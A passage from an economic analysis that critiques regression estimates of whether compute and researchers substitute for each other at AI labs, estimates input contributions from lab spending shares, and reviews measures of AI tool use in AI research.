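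This compute model ignores the size of the models that labs are trying to improve. An experiment that was informative about GPT-2 may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore try a second version, the experiments model, which replaces research compute with the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest models:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

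The constant x allows for smaller tests. If a lab can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. The same cost minimisation then gives

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute)

With this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is well within statistical error of zero. If σ is zero, staff and experiments are perfect complements, and extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

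The two models give different results because they price the same purchases differently. One uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages. Labs shifted their spending towards compute, as one would expect if it can replace staff. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. Labs still shifted their spending towards experiments, as one would expect if experiments are something they can't do without.

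The table gives both estimates and the checks that Whitfill and Wu ran. Standard errors are in parentheses. The figures in square brackets also allow for errors in the data, so most are larger. To calculate them, Whitfill and Wu added random noise to each variable, with more noise for variables they trusted less, and re-estimated the model many times.

| Sample or method | Observations | Compute model | Experiments model |
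|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) [0.66] | −0.10 (0.18) [0.42] |
| From 2020 on | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) [0.63] | −0.77 (0.46) [0.57] |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) [0.45] | −0.13 (0.13) [0.42] |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) [0.81] | −0.01 (0.28) [0.42] |
| Different compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) [0.12] | −0.13 (0.12) [0.16] |
| Local wages as instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

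Whitfill and Wu say that the results are qualitatively similar in every case, which is a generous reading of the compute model. With different compute prices, its estimate of σ falls to 0.89. A value below 1 implies complements rather than substitutes, but 0.89 is too close to 1 to rule out either. The estimate for 2020 onward, the years most like the present, is less than one standard error above 1.

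### What drives the compute model

The figure of 0.89 seems to come from an exchange about the draft. If better algorithms make experiments cheaper, then the effective price of compute has fallen further than rental prices have. Whitfill and Wu assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, added this to the fall in the price of compute, and got 0.89.

However, an adjustment to the price calls for the same adjustment to the quantity. If each FLOP does twice as much, a lab with the same chips has twice as much effective compute per employee. Working through the cost minimisation again, with A for algorithmic efficiency, gives

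ln(A × K/H) = constant + σ × ln(A × w/r)

A should adjust both the quantity of compute and its price, but Whitfill and Wu describe adjusting only prices. Treating every variable as a steady trend gives a rough estimate of the full adjustment's effect. Slopes of 2.58 without the adjustment and 0.89 with it imply that wages relative to compute prices rose by about 0.55 log units a year, and research compute per employee by about 1.42. If A doubles every eight months, it grows by 1.04 log units a year. Adding that to both trends gives a σ of about 1.5 (2.46 / 1.59). Compute and staff would be substitutes again, though weaker ones than in the main estimate.

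The estimate can move this much because it depends almost entirely on trends over time. The regressions include lab effects but no year effects, so the slope mostly reflects that compute became cheaper over a decade in which labs also used far more of it per employee. Labs did so partly because compute was cheaper, but also because researchers discovered that larger models work better and investors became willing to pay for them. The regression counts the whole increase as a response to the lower price. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the growth of training runs over time explains much of the variation in their data.

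Year effects would remove the shared trend, but they would leave very little variation in relative prices. All labs rent or buy similar chips at similar prices, so most of the remaining variation would come from differences in wages, and for three of the four labs most of the wage data are estimates from job adverts and salary websites.

### Training compute on both sides

The experiments model has a more basic problem. Because Whitfill and Wu set research compute to a third of training compute, the variable they want to explain contains one of the variables they use to explain it. Their regression amounts to

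ln(training compute) − ln(3) − ln(H) = constant + b × ln(w/r) + c × ln(training compute)

where b is the estimate of σ. Moving the terms around gives

ln(H) = constant − b × ln(w/r) + (1 − c) × ln(training compute)

Ordinary least squares gives the same b in either form. Research compute no longer appears in the rewritten equation, and b is just the relationship between headcount and relative prices, with its sign reversed. An estimate of −0.10 means that, at the same level of training compute, a lab's headcount was 0.10% higher when wages were 1% higher relative to the price of compute. This doesn't measure whether researchers can do without experiments. The model also explains 98% of the variation in research compute per employee, but partly because training compute is on both sides of the equation.

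Whitfill and Wu warn in a footnote that "the frontier experiments estimate could be badly wrong" if the ratio of research to training compute has changed a lot. They say they are in effect assuming that the number of frontier experiments "has been constant over time".

That assumption contradicts the result. If the number of experiments never changed and staff are perfect complements to experiments, headcount should not have changed either. But according to Cunningham and colleagues, headcount at Anthropic and OpenAI grew 2- to 3-fold a year between 2022 and 2024 in Whitfill and Wu's own data.

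The contradiction can arise because the regression estimates b and c separately, although the theory says that c must equal 1 − σ. With that restriction in place, the equation becomes

ln(H) = constant + σ × ln(r × training compute / w)

so headcount should grow with the cost of a frontier experiment relative to wages. Suppose training compute grows 4-fold a year and its price falls by 40% a year relative to wages. The relative cost of an experiment then rises 2.4-fold a year. Headcount growth of 2- to 3-fold would put σ between 0.8 and 1.3. These growth rates are only illustrative, and the calculation still relies on the one-third assumption, but the strong complementarity is gone.

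The problem also undermines an argument for preferring the experiments model. Whitfill and Wu reason that if the compute model were right, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ. But in their data, training compute is research compute times three, so adding it could change the estimate even if the compute model were right.

### Standard errors from four labs

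Observations from the same lab in different years are not independent. If DeepMind had unusually high compute per employee in 2019, it probably did in 2020 too. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by clustering their standard errors by lab, which treats each lab, rather than each year, as a separate piece of evidence. This method works well with several dozen clusters. With only four labs, it has to estimate the spread of a distribution from four draws, and it usually makes the results look more precise than they are. The observations are also unevenly divided among the labs, with 11 of the 27 from DeepMind and only two or three from DeepSeek.

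A simple correction is to use a wider range. With only four clusters, the usual adjustment extends a 95% range 3.2 standard errors in each direction, instead of the roughly 2 used with many clusters. With the standard errors that allow for bad data, the wider range for σ is 0.5 to 4.7 in the compute model and −1.4 to 1.2 in the experiments model. Both ranges include 1, so we can't tell from either model whether compute and staff are substitutes or complements.

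Researchers with few clusters often use the wild cluster bootstrap, which randomly flips the signs of each cluster's errors and checks how often chance alone produces a result as large as the real one. Four labs allow 16 patterns of flips. Each pattern and its opposite give results of the same size, so the smallest p-value the method can normally produce is 2 in 16, or 0.125. With this method, no result from four labs could meet the conventional threshold of 0.05, however strong the true relationship was. More elaborate versions of the bootstrap can formally avoid this limit, but they still rely on data from only four labs.

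### Do labs minimise costs?

Both models assume that labs buy compute and labour at known prices and adjust the mix freely. One reader of the draft doubted this for several reasons. Labs pay employees largely in shares, whose value has risen enormously, so a salary can be a poor guide to what a researcher costs. Some compute comes through partnerships with investors, such as Amazon's deal with Anthropic, and the lab may not pay the market price for it. A lab that is growing quickly may run out of managers to train new employees and so buy chips instead, even if wages have not risen. Labs also buy compute to serve customers or for later use, as well as for research.

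Whitfill and Wu agreed that costs like these could bias their estimate, especially if the costs changed over time. They suggested adding the previous year's headcount to the regression, which would partly capture the difficulty of growing fast.

Both of them later joined Cunningham and colleagues, who call the study's findings inconclusive. They point to the quality of the data and say it is unclear whether labs need more experimental compute as their training runs grow, which is where the study's two models differ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the study for the possibility that experimental compute is a strong complement to research labour, which is only one of the study's two answers, and leaves experimental compute out of its own model.

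### Research papers instead of labs

An older study does include an output. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, looked at computer vision models from papers published between 2012 and 2021. Their main regression covers 136 models, 96 of which classify images and 40 of which find objects in them. The unit is a paper and its team of authors, so there are far more observations than in a panel of labs. They estimate

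log(progress) = year effect + β × log(compute) + γ × log(human capital) + error

Progress is a model's improvement, in log-odds, over earlier models that the literature treats as its baseline. Going from 75% to 80% accuracy, for example, counts as 0.29. Compute is the amount used in the final training run.

Human capital is the more original measure. Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict each paper's citations and the standing of the journal or conference that published it. The network had to compress all its data on the authors, such as their earlier publications and their institution's grants, into one number, which serves as the measure of human capital. On papers not used in training, that number explained more than 55% of the variation in each outcome, four to five times as much as common measures like past citations.

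Besiroglu and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.145 to 0.176 for compute and 0.278 to 0.298 for human capital. Doubling compute therefore speeds up progress by 11 to 13%, and doubling human capital by 21 to 23%. But an input's contribution also depends on how fast it grows. Compute in prominent models was doubling about every six months, which would speed up progress by 22 to 28% a year. To match that, teams would have had to double their human capital every year.

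They also tested how easily compute and human capital can replace each other by adding a term for the squared difference between their logs. The estimates of σ cluster tightly around 1, between Whitfill and Wu's two values. This is weaker support for σ = 1 than it looks, because the equation is an approximation that is accurate only when σ is close to 1.

Much of this may not carry over to today's labs. The year effects assume that every team can build on everything published so far, which was roughly true of computer vision in the 2010s. Besiroglu and colleagues note that if some skilled teams kept trade secrets, their regression would count the benefit as human capital. They also excluded papers that reported too little about compute, which they suspect makes compute look more effective than it is. Errors in the compute estimates and unrecorded trial runs before the final run would make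 it look less effective.

Well-regarded teams may also get more compute. The regression accounts for this only to the extent that its measure of human capital is accurate. If compute helps a team publish papers that attract citations, that measure partly reflects the team's past compute.

### When success attracts money and staff

Regressing capability on inputs has the same problem at the level of labs. More compute improves a lab's models, but better models also attract customers, investors and job applicants, which lets the lab buy more compute and hire more staff. A regression can't separate these two effects, and will usually overestimate how much the inputs contribute to capability.

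Suppose one more log unit of compute really adds b points of capability, and each extra point of capability brings the lab d log units of compute. Let V be the variance in compute that has nothing to do with capability, and U the variance in capability that has nothing to do with compute, such as luck with a training run. The regression then estimates

(b × V + d × U) / (V + d² × U)

If b is 5, d is 0.05, V is 0.04 and U is 4, the estimated effect of compute is 8 instead of 5. That is 60% too high, even though a lab that is one point ahead gets only about 5% more compute. More years of data would not shrink this error.

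Whitfill and Wu's regression has prices on the right-hand side where the capability regression has inputs, so the problem takes a different form. In their example, AI researchers become more productive in general. Labs would compete harder for them, which would raise wages, and each researcher would also use more compute. Compute per employee and relative wages would then rise together even if no lab had replaced staff with compute.

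#### Instruments

Economists often deal with this by using an instrument, which shifts the input or price they are studying and affects the outcome only through that shift. Whitfill and Wu use the local wage for skilled workers, converted at the current exchange rate. A lab in an expensive city has to pay its researchers more, whether or not they are unusually productive. With this instrument, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ to be 2.77 in the compute model and 0.13 in the experiments model, close to the original results.

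First, the instrument must strongly affect the price. A common measure of this is the first-stage F-statistic, which should be at least 10 by an old rule of thumb. It is 125 in the compute model but 9.9 in the experiments model, so the figure of 0.13 deserves little weight.

The second requirement is that local wages affect compute per employee only through what the lab pays. The data can't confirm this. Whitfill and Wu argue that wages in a city are unlikely to change how a global company does research. But a technology boom in San Francisco raises local wages and makes investors more willing to pay for chips. The labs' own hiring may also push wages up. OpenAI and Anthropic are in the same city, so the four labs provide only about three separate series of local wages, and those series have trends. Whitfill and Wu say they are still looking for better instruments.

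A sudden change in chip supply would be a better candidate for a regression with capability as the outcome. US export controls limited Chinese labs' access to chips for political reasons, not because of how well any particular lab was doing. A researcher could compare labs inside and outside China before and after the controls. This comparison would assume that the two groups were on similar paths beforehand and that the controls affected capability only by reducing compute. If Chinese labs responded by working harder on efficiency, the comparison would understate the effect of compute.

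#### Timing and investment

A simpler remedy is to relate this year's capability to last year's inputs, since last year's investors can't have been responding to a model that didn't exist yet. This works only if they did not foresee the model's success. In practice, investors pay for chips because they expect good models, and a lab with an excellent team this year probably had one last year, which could already have attracted money.

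Economists who study factories have two more methods. The first looks at year-to-year changes and uses older values of the inputs as instruments for recent changes. It needs many firms, and it works only if the unexplained part of a firm's performance doesn't persist for long. The second infers a firm's productivity from its investment, assuming that more productive firms always invest more and that nothing else hidden from the researcher affects investment. Studies of this kind typically cover hundreds or thousands of factories, but there are few AI labs. The labs' investment also depends heavily on their backers' enthusiasm, which violates the second method's assumption.

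#### Experiments inside a lab

Random assignment avoids all these requirements, because it does not depend on how well a team would have done anyway. Whitfill and Wu say they plan randomised trials to measure how well labour substitutes for compute. Human researchers are the expensive part of such a trial, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour each team gets instead. The results would apply to human researchers only if AI labour combines with experiments in the same way as human labour.

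## Estimates from what labs spend

Until somebody runs such trials, a lab's budget can also be used to estimate how much each input contributes. Cunningham and colleagues assume, as Whitfill and Wu do, that labs get their research effort as cheaply as they can, but they use this assumption to find elasticities directly. If it holds, the elasticity of research effort with respect to an input equals that input's share of research spending. An estimate requires only one year of one lab's accounts and no measure of capability.

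### From cost shares to elasticities

As before, H is staff, w is the wage, K is research compute, r is its price and F is research effort. The derivation has three steps.

1. As in Whitfill and Wu's model, the last dollar adds the same research effort, m, whether it goes to staff or to compute. One more unit of compute costs r, so it adds m × r to research effort. One more unit of staff adds m × w.
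2. Suppose that doubling both inputs doubles research effort. By a result known as Euler's theorem, total effort is then each input's quantity times what one more unit of it adds, summed over the inputs: F = m × r × K + m × w × H.
3. The elasticity for compute is what one more unit adds (m × r), times K, divided by F. The m cancels, which leaves r × K / (r × K + w × H), the share of spending that goes to compute. The same steps for staff give the staff share.

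If a lab spends $1 million on staff and $2 million on compute, raising both by 1% costs $30,000 and raises research effort by 1%. Raising only compute by 1% costs $20,000 and, since every dollar is equally productive, raises effort by two thirds of 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the assumption in step 2, though it looks strong, does not restrict the model, because research effort has no natural unit. If doubling both staff and compute less than doubles the algorithmic gains, the shortfall appears in the return to research, which they estimate separately.

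With the elasticities in hand, growth in research effort is a weighted sum:

growth in F = staff share × growth in staff + compute share × growth in compute

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Suppose, in round numbers, that staff grows 2.5-fold a year (0.92 in logs) and research compute grows 3.3-fold (1.19 in logs), as fast as the world's stock of AI chips. Weighting staff growth by one third and compute growth by two thirds gives 1.10, so research effort grows about 3-fold a year. Staff growth accounts for 0.31 of the 1.10, or 28%.

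| Staff share of research spending | Yearly growth in research effort | Part of the growth that staff supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2-fold | 8% |
| 25% | 3.1-fold | 20% |
| 33% | 3.0-fold | 28% |
| 50% | 2.9-fold | 43% |
| 75% | 2.7-fold | 70% |

The share barely affects the total, because the two inputs grow at similar rates, but it changes the contribution of staff almost one for one.

These are contributions to research effort, which improves algorithms. Capability also rises because labs put more compute into final training runs. A rough calculation can combine the two effects, using figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect: 6.5 ECI points per log unit of effective compute, algorithms that get 3-fold more efficient a year, and training compute that grows about 4.5-fold a year. Together they predict a gain of 17 points a year, close to the 15 observed. Training compute accounts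 for 58% of the predicted gain and better algorithms for 42%. If staff accounts for 28% of the algorithmic part, it accounts for about 12% of the whole, and research and training compute together account for the remaining 88%. With a staff share of one half, the 12% becomes 18%.

This is about the best estimate the published numbers allow for staff and compute together. It divides up past growth but does not predict what would happen if one input stopped growing. If staff and compute are strong complements, freezing headcount would reduce progress by far more than 12%.

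### What the accounts show

Epoch AI has broken down spending at three labs. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, published detailed accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports of its projections in December 2025. In millions of dollars:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
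|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Staff as a share of staff plus R&D compute | at most 41% | 25% | 28% |

The method uses the staff share in the last row, which excludes compute for customers because that compute produces no research. For the two Chinese labs, this share is slightly below the one third in the illustration. But the staff line covers every employee, and the "other" line is the remainder that Epoch AI could not identify, which might include data that the labs bought for training. If the entire "other" line were research spending, the staff share would fall to 17% at MiniMax and 24% at Z.ai.

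Anthropic's 41% is an upper limit, and that limit now looks too low. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, allows a partial check. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the filing lists revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion for 2025. Anthropic's expenses were therefore $12.65 billion, about $3 billion more than Epoch AI estimated.

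The missing $3 billion is probably not compute. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's two compute items total $6.8 billion for the year, which leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter, a plausible increase from about $2 billion in the third. If all $3 billion went to staff and other costs, the upper limit rises from 41% to 59%.

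Comparing labs could also help estimate how easily compute substitutes for staff. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. If Anthropic pays that much more for labour but spends the same share on staff as Chinese labs do, the elasticity of substitution is near 1. A higher staff share at Anthropic would suggest that staff and compute are complements. But Anthropic's accounts can't distinguish these cases, because they are consistent with a staff share anywhere from well below the Chinese labs' to twice as high.

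### Experiments and final runs

R&D compute spending covers both experiments, which are part of research effort, and final training runs, which turn the results into a model. The cost-share method should count only the spending on experiments.

The estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went into final runs rests on separate calculations for the total and for the final runs. For the total, Epoch AI started from press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years", so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion, which made the total $5 billion. The press reports drew on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

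Epoch AI estimated spending on final runs by adding up the estimated cost of the models that OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025, a window that allows for the delay between training and release. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the total of about $500 million. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million, while the low figures together give $130 million and the high figures together give $1.2 billion. The 10% share for final runs could therefore plausibly be off by a factor of two. Even the high figure leaves about three quarters of the money for experiments and other research.

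Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for the two Chinese labs. They know the spending from the accounts and estimate the cost of each final run from the model's training compute:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed of the chip × fraction of that speed achieved) × price of chip time

They assume that pretraining achieves 15 to 35% of peak speed, and they match each period's spending with models released a quarter later. Final training runs account for 22.6% of R&D compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues mention similar proportions for OLMo 3, a family of fully open research models.

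Denain and Wu expected labs behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs, because they can copy what already works and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is 12.2%, the same as Z.ai's, although Denain and Wu call that a lower bound because they could not remove the experiments behind those models.

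Denain and Wu put MiniMax's R&D compute at $141 million for the four quarters to September 2025, but Epoch AI's breakdown has $142 million for the last three of those quarters alone. Unless MiniMax spent nothing on R&D compute in the last quarter of 2024, one of these figures is wrong. If the four-quarter total is too low, the 22.6% is too high.

Excluding the final runs changes the cost shares only slightly, raising the staff share from 25% to 30% at MiniMax and from 28% to 31% at Z.ai. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because they waste more chip time on failed jobs and waiting than final runs do.

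### Labs that cannot buy enough chips

Step 1 of the derivation assumes that a lab can buy as much compute as it wants at the going price. A lab that can't would pay more than that price for another chip, but its accounts record only what it paid, so its compute share understates what compute is worth to it.

Suppose a lab spends 70% of its research budget on compute and would pay v times the market price for more. The elasticity for compute is then

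0.7v / (0.7v + 0.3)

If v is 1, this is 70%, as in the accounts. With the same accounts, it rises to 82% if v is 2 and 88% if v is 3, and the contribution of staff falls from 30% to 18% and 12%.

Chinese labs are the obvious case, because US export controls limit which chips they can get. Some buyers in China evidently want more chips than they can get legally. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Nobody knows how much MiniMax or Z.ai would pay for extra compute, so the 25% and 28% can't be corrected, but they are probably too high as elasticities for staff. Z.ai's figure is also inflated because, according to Denain and Wu, it covers compute services from other companies but not the hardware that Z.ai owns.

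American labs are short of compute too. Anthropic said in a filing quoted by Tom's Hardware that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". In the first half of 2026, it took in $16.3 billion from customers and spent $2.4 billion on serving them, so each dollar of serving compute brought in almost $7. An extra dollar would have brought in less, but if customers were waiting, Anthropic could have moved chips from research to serving and earned several times what the chips cost. It kept them on research, which suggests that it valued research compute at well above the purchase price.

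The derivation also requires the price of the last unit of compute, while the accounts give the average price, and the two can differ. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed a fall in its third-quarter 2026 margins mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute at higher cost. Anthropic also buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its current compute spending reflects earlier forecasts of its needs.

Staff can be scarce too. If a lab would hire more good researchers at the current wage but can't find them or train them fast enough, its staff share is also too low. The shares are wrong only to the extent that one shortage is worse than the other. For the labs with accounts to study, the evidence of a chip shortage is much better than the evidence of a staff shortage.

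### Pay in shares

Stock-based pay distorts the spending shares in the opposite direction, making staff look cheaper than they are. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that Anthropic booked $1.2 billion of stock-based pay in 2025 and $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Neither figure includes the company's restricted stock units, promises of shares that employees earn over about four years. These pay out only if Anthropic goes public, and accounting rules keep their cost off the books until then.

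Anthropic says that if it had gone public on June 30, 2026, it would have booked $2.9 billion immediately and another $23.7 billion over an average of about 2.1 years. Spread evenly, the $23.7 billion comes to about $11 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic was spending on compute for training, research and internal use.

Anthropic's revenue and operating loss for the first half of 2026 imply expenses of $17 billion, including $9 billion for compute and about $3 billion for marketing and fees to partners. That leaves roughly $5 billion for staff and everything else. Compute for training, research and internal use was at least $5.9 billion, so staff made up at most about 46% of combined spending on staff and this compute. Adding the $2.9 billion of unbooked stock raises the limit to 57%, although employees earned some of that stock in earlier periods.

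Weighting Anthropic's growth rates by these shares gives an estimate of how much staff and compute each contributed. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, the company grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 30, 2026, or 2.7-fold a year. If its research compute grew 4.9-fold, as the minimums in the filing suggest, and the price of compute stayed the same, research effort grew between 3.5- and 4.2-fold. Staff supplied 45% of that growth if their share is 57%, but only 17% if it is 25%, as at MiniMax. The accounts don't establish which figure is right, even though Anthropic has the best recent disclosures of any lab.

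Cunningham and colleagues also suggest working from total spending. Growth in research effort equals growth in spending minus growth in input prices, so this method doesn't require counting researchers or chips. It still requires each input's share of spending, because the price index is an average of wages and compute prices weighted by those shares. They note that no existing index fits AI research, where compute prices fall quickly but wages don't.

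### Inputs outside the budget

The cost shares add up to 100%, so anything a lab doesn't pay for gets an elasticity of zero. A lab pays nothing for a published training method or an idea that a new employee brings from a rival, and may pay very little for the outputs of a stronger model. Even if free outside ideas drive half of a lab's progress, the method attributes all of it to the lab's own staff and compute. MiniMax and Z.ai probably gain more from such sources than Anthropic does, so the labs' progress may have different causes even if their cost shares are similar.

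A separate problem is that labs may misjudge what each input is worth. Cunningham and colleagues reply that even if labs do not minimise costs perfectly, their spending reflects what they believe each input is worth, so the shares "remain informative about the elasticities". This is a reasonable answer, since labs run many experiments and have a lot of money at stake, so their beliefs are probably better than an outsider's guess. But labs also read the same papers and hire from one another, so they could share the same mistakes. If they all overrate compute, comparing their budgets won't reveal it.

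The reply doesn't work when there are shortages. If a lab can't get all the chips it wants, its spending understates even what it believes compute is worth. The compute share is then best read as a lower bound, unless staff are just as scarce.

### The threshold for accelerating progress

Cunningham and colleagues use their model to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or chips. If the return to research is 1 and each log unit of effective compute adds 6.5 ECI points, this would require each extra ECI point to raise research effort by at least 15%. They estimate the actual figure at about 9%, based on a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a 4-fold productivity gain, though the researchers think this reported gain is probably too high.

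Cost shares give a second way to estimate that figure. The gain in research effort from one ECI point should equal AI labour's share of research spending times γ, which measures how far a more capable model can substitute for running more copies of a weaker one. Cunningham and colleagues derive a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 from older studies. At 0.3, AI labour would have to make up about half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold. At 0.15, the gain would fall just short of the threshold even if AI labour made up all of the spending.

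## AI tool use as a third input

Outsiders don't know what share of a lab's research budget goes to AI labour. Labs have published other measures of how much their researchers use AI, but each lab has chosen its own, and most of the figures date from 2026.

Anthropic mainly measures its use of AI tools by counting code. The Decoder reports that, according to Anthropic, its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's production codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Google reports a similar figure for its new code. Anthropic also measures autonomy with its R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of the company's research its models lead. It has tested Claude's judgement too, by asking it to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's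 *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same 64% as the share of cases in which Claude beat the researcher, which is a stronger claim.

OpenAI has published the most on AI tool use. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate, but the length of task that agents can handle depends heavily on the rate required. The November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that agents completed 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March.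 Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates the longest tasks on which agents succeed 80% of the time. For OpenAI the estimate is about 16 minutes, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and for Google it is about nine minutes.

OpenAI also values its researchers' use of coding agents at API prices, the prices outside customers pay. The typical researcher used $162 worth a day in July and more than $600 by mid-August, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI revealed how much its researchers spend on programming AI agents*. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives $1,500 for September and $2,400 for October. The agents' running time, measured in agent-workdays of eight hours, rose from 0.5 to 5.7 a day for each researcher, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских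 задач* (2026).

| Lab | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of production code that Claude writes | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (2026) |
| Anthropic | Next-step choices that match a researcher's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| OpenAI | Daily agent use by the typical researcher, at API prices | $162 (July 2026) | $2,400 (October 2026) |
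| OpenAI | Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 (August 2026) | 5.7 (October 2026) |
| OpenAI | Two- to four-hour tasks that agents complete alone | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |

### Why the figures don't fit in one column

The share of code written by AI can't serve for long as a panel's measure of tool use, because it can't exceed 100%. Once Claude writes 80% of the code, the share can grow by only another quarter, however much more work Claude does. A similar measure is already near its limit at OpenAI, where the coding agent Codex produces 99.8% of the text that AI models generate internally each week.

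Spending has no ceiling, but it doesn't rise in proportion to running time. Between mid-August and October, the typical OpenAI researcher's spending quadrupled, while agent-workdays rose only about 1.8-fold. In natural logs, the increases are 1.39 and 0.61. If the same gain in capability accompanied both increases, the gain per log unit estimated by a regression would be more than twice as large for running time as for spending. Part of the difference may come from more expensive models or agents that produce more text per hour.

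Spending on AI is also very unequal among researchers. The researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day in October, almost ten times the median, so a lab that published an average would look far more dependent on AI than one that published a median. And OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

The series are also short. Epoch AI estimated that spending doubled monthly by fitting trend lines whose slope could change partway through. But spending barely rose between June and July, and the median rose by only 62% from September to October. A panel with one observation per lab per year would show all of this as a single year of heavy use.

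Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a common yardstick, a list of the tasks that make up AI research, so that outsiders could track which tasks people still do. OpenAI has since used it to sort its agents' output into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. If other labs reported agent-workdays by phase, the figures could form one column in a comparison of labs. OpenAI's figures show why the phases matter, since high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of its agents' output in August.

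The spending figures cast doubt on the assumption from the industry totals that AI labour is still a small part of research budgets. At $2,400 a day and 250 working days a year, the median researcher at OpenAI uses $600,000 of agents a year at the prices OpenAI charges customers, about as much as many labs pay a researcher. OpenAI's real costs are presumably well below those prices, but even a third of that amount would be a significant expense.

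### Adoption, feedback and shared tools

Even with consistent figures, timing would be a problem. Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked, and Anthropic's heavy use began only after Claude Code came out. If all the leading labs adopt agents within about a year of each other, the year effects absorb most of the gain. For example, if agents sped up algorithmic progress by 20% at one lab and 15% at another, the comparison would pick up only the difference of five percentage points.

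Better models also make better tools, so capability affects tool use. OpenAI's chart of daily spending per researcher stays near $150 from June into July, then climbs to roughly $600 by late August. The best guess of the programmer Simon Willison (2026) is that staff got access in late July to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the extra spending did little to build Astra, because the model already existed. But the lab's tool use and capability would still rise together in 2026 data, so a regression would attribute the better model to the tools.

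Researchers could avoid this problem if a lab suddenly lost its AI tools for a reason unrelated to its research progress. Something similar happened at OpenAI on August 7, when it required staff to run Astra only in high-security environments because early evidence suggested that the model might have dangerous hacking skills. OpenAI reports that the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week. But the computing power used for the same work on other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the fall. If staff switch coding agents as easily as they switched models here, we will learn little from the loss of one tool about how much tools in general contribute.

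A lab with a mediocre model can also pay for a rival's tools, such as Claude Code or Codex, and its research then speeds up when those tools improve. In that case, the lab's own ECI score is a poor guide to the quality of the tools it uses. The leaders still have an advantage because they can use their own models before anyone else can buy them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

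At 15 ECI points a year, a three-month head start is roughly 4 points. Using Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 9% more research effort per point, which is probably generous, those 4 points would increase research effort by about 40%. But if Anthropic always had the same lead, its lab effect would absorb the benefit.

### The size of effect to look for

At Cunningham and colleagues' 6.5 ECI points per log unit, algorithms that become 3-fold more efficient each year add

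6.5 × ln(3) = 7.1 points a year

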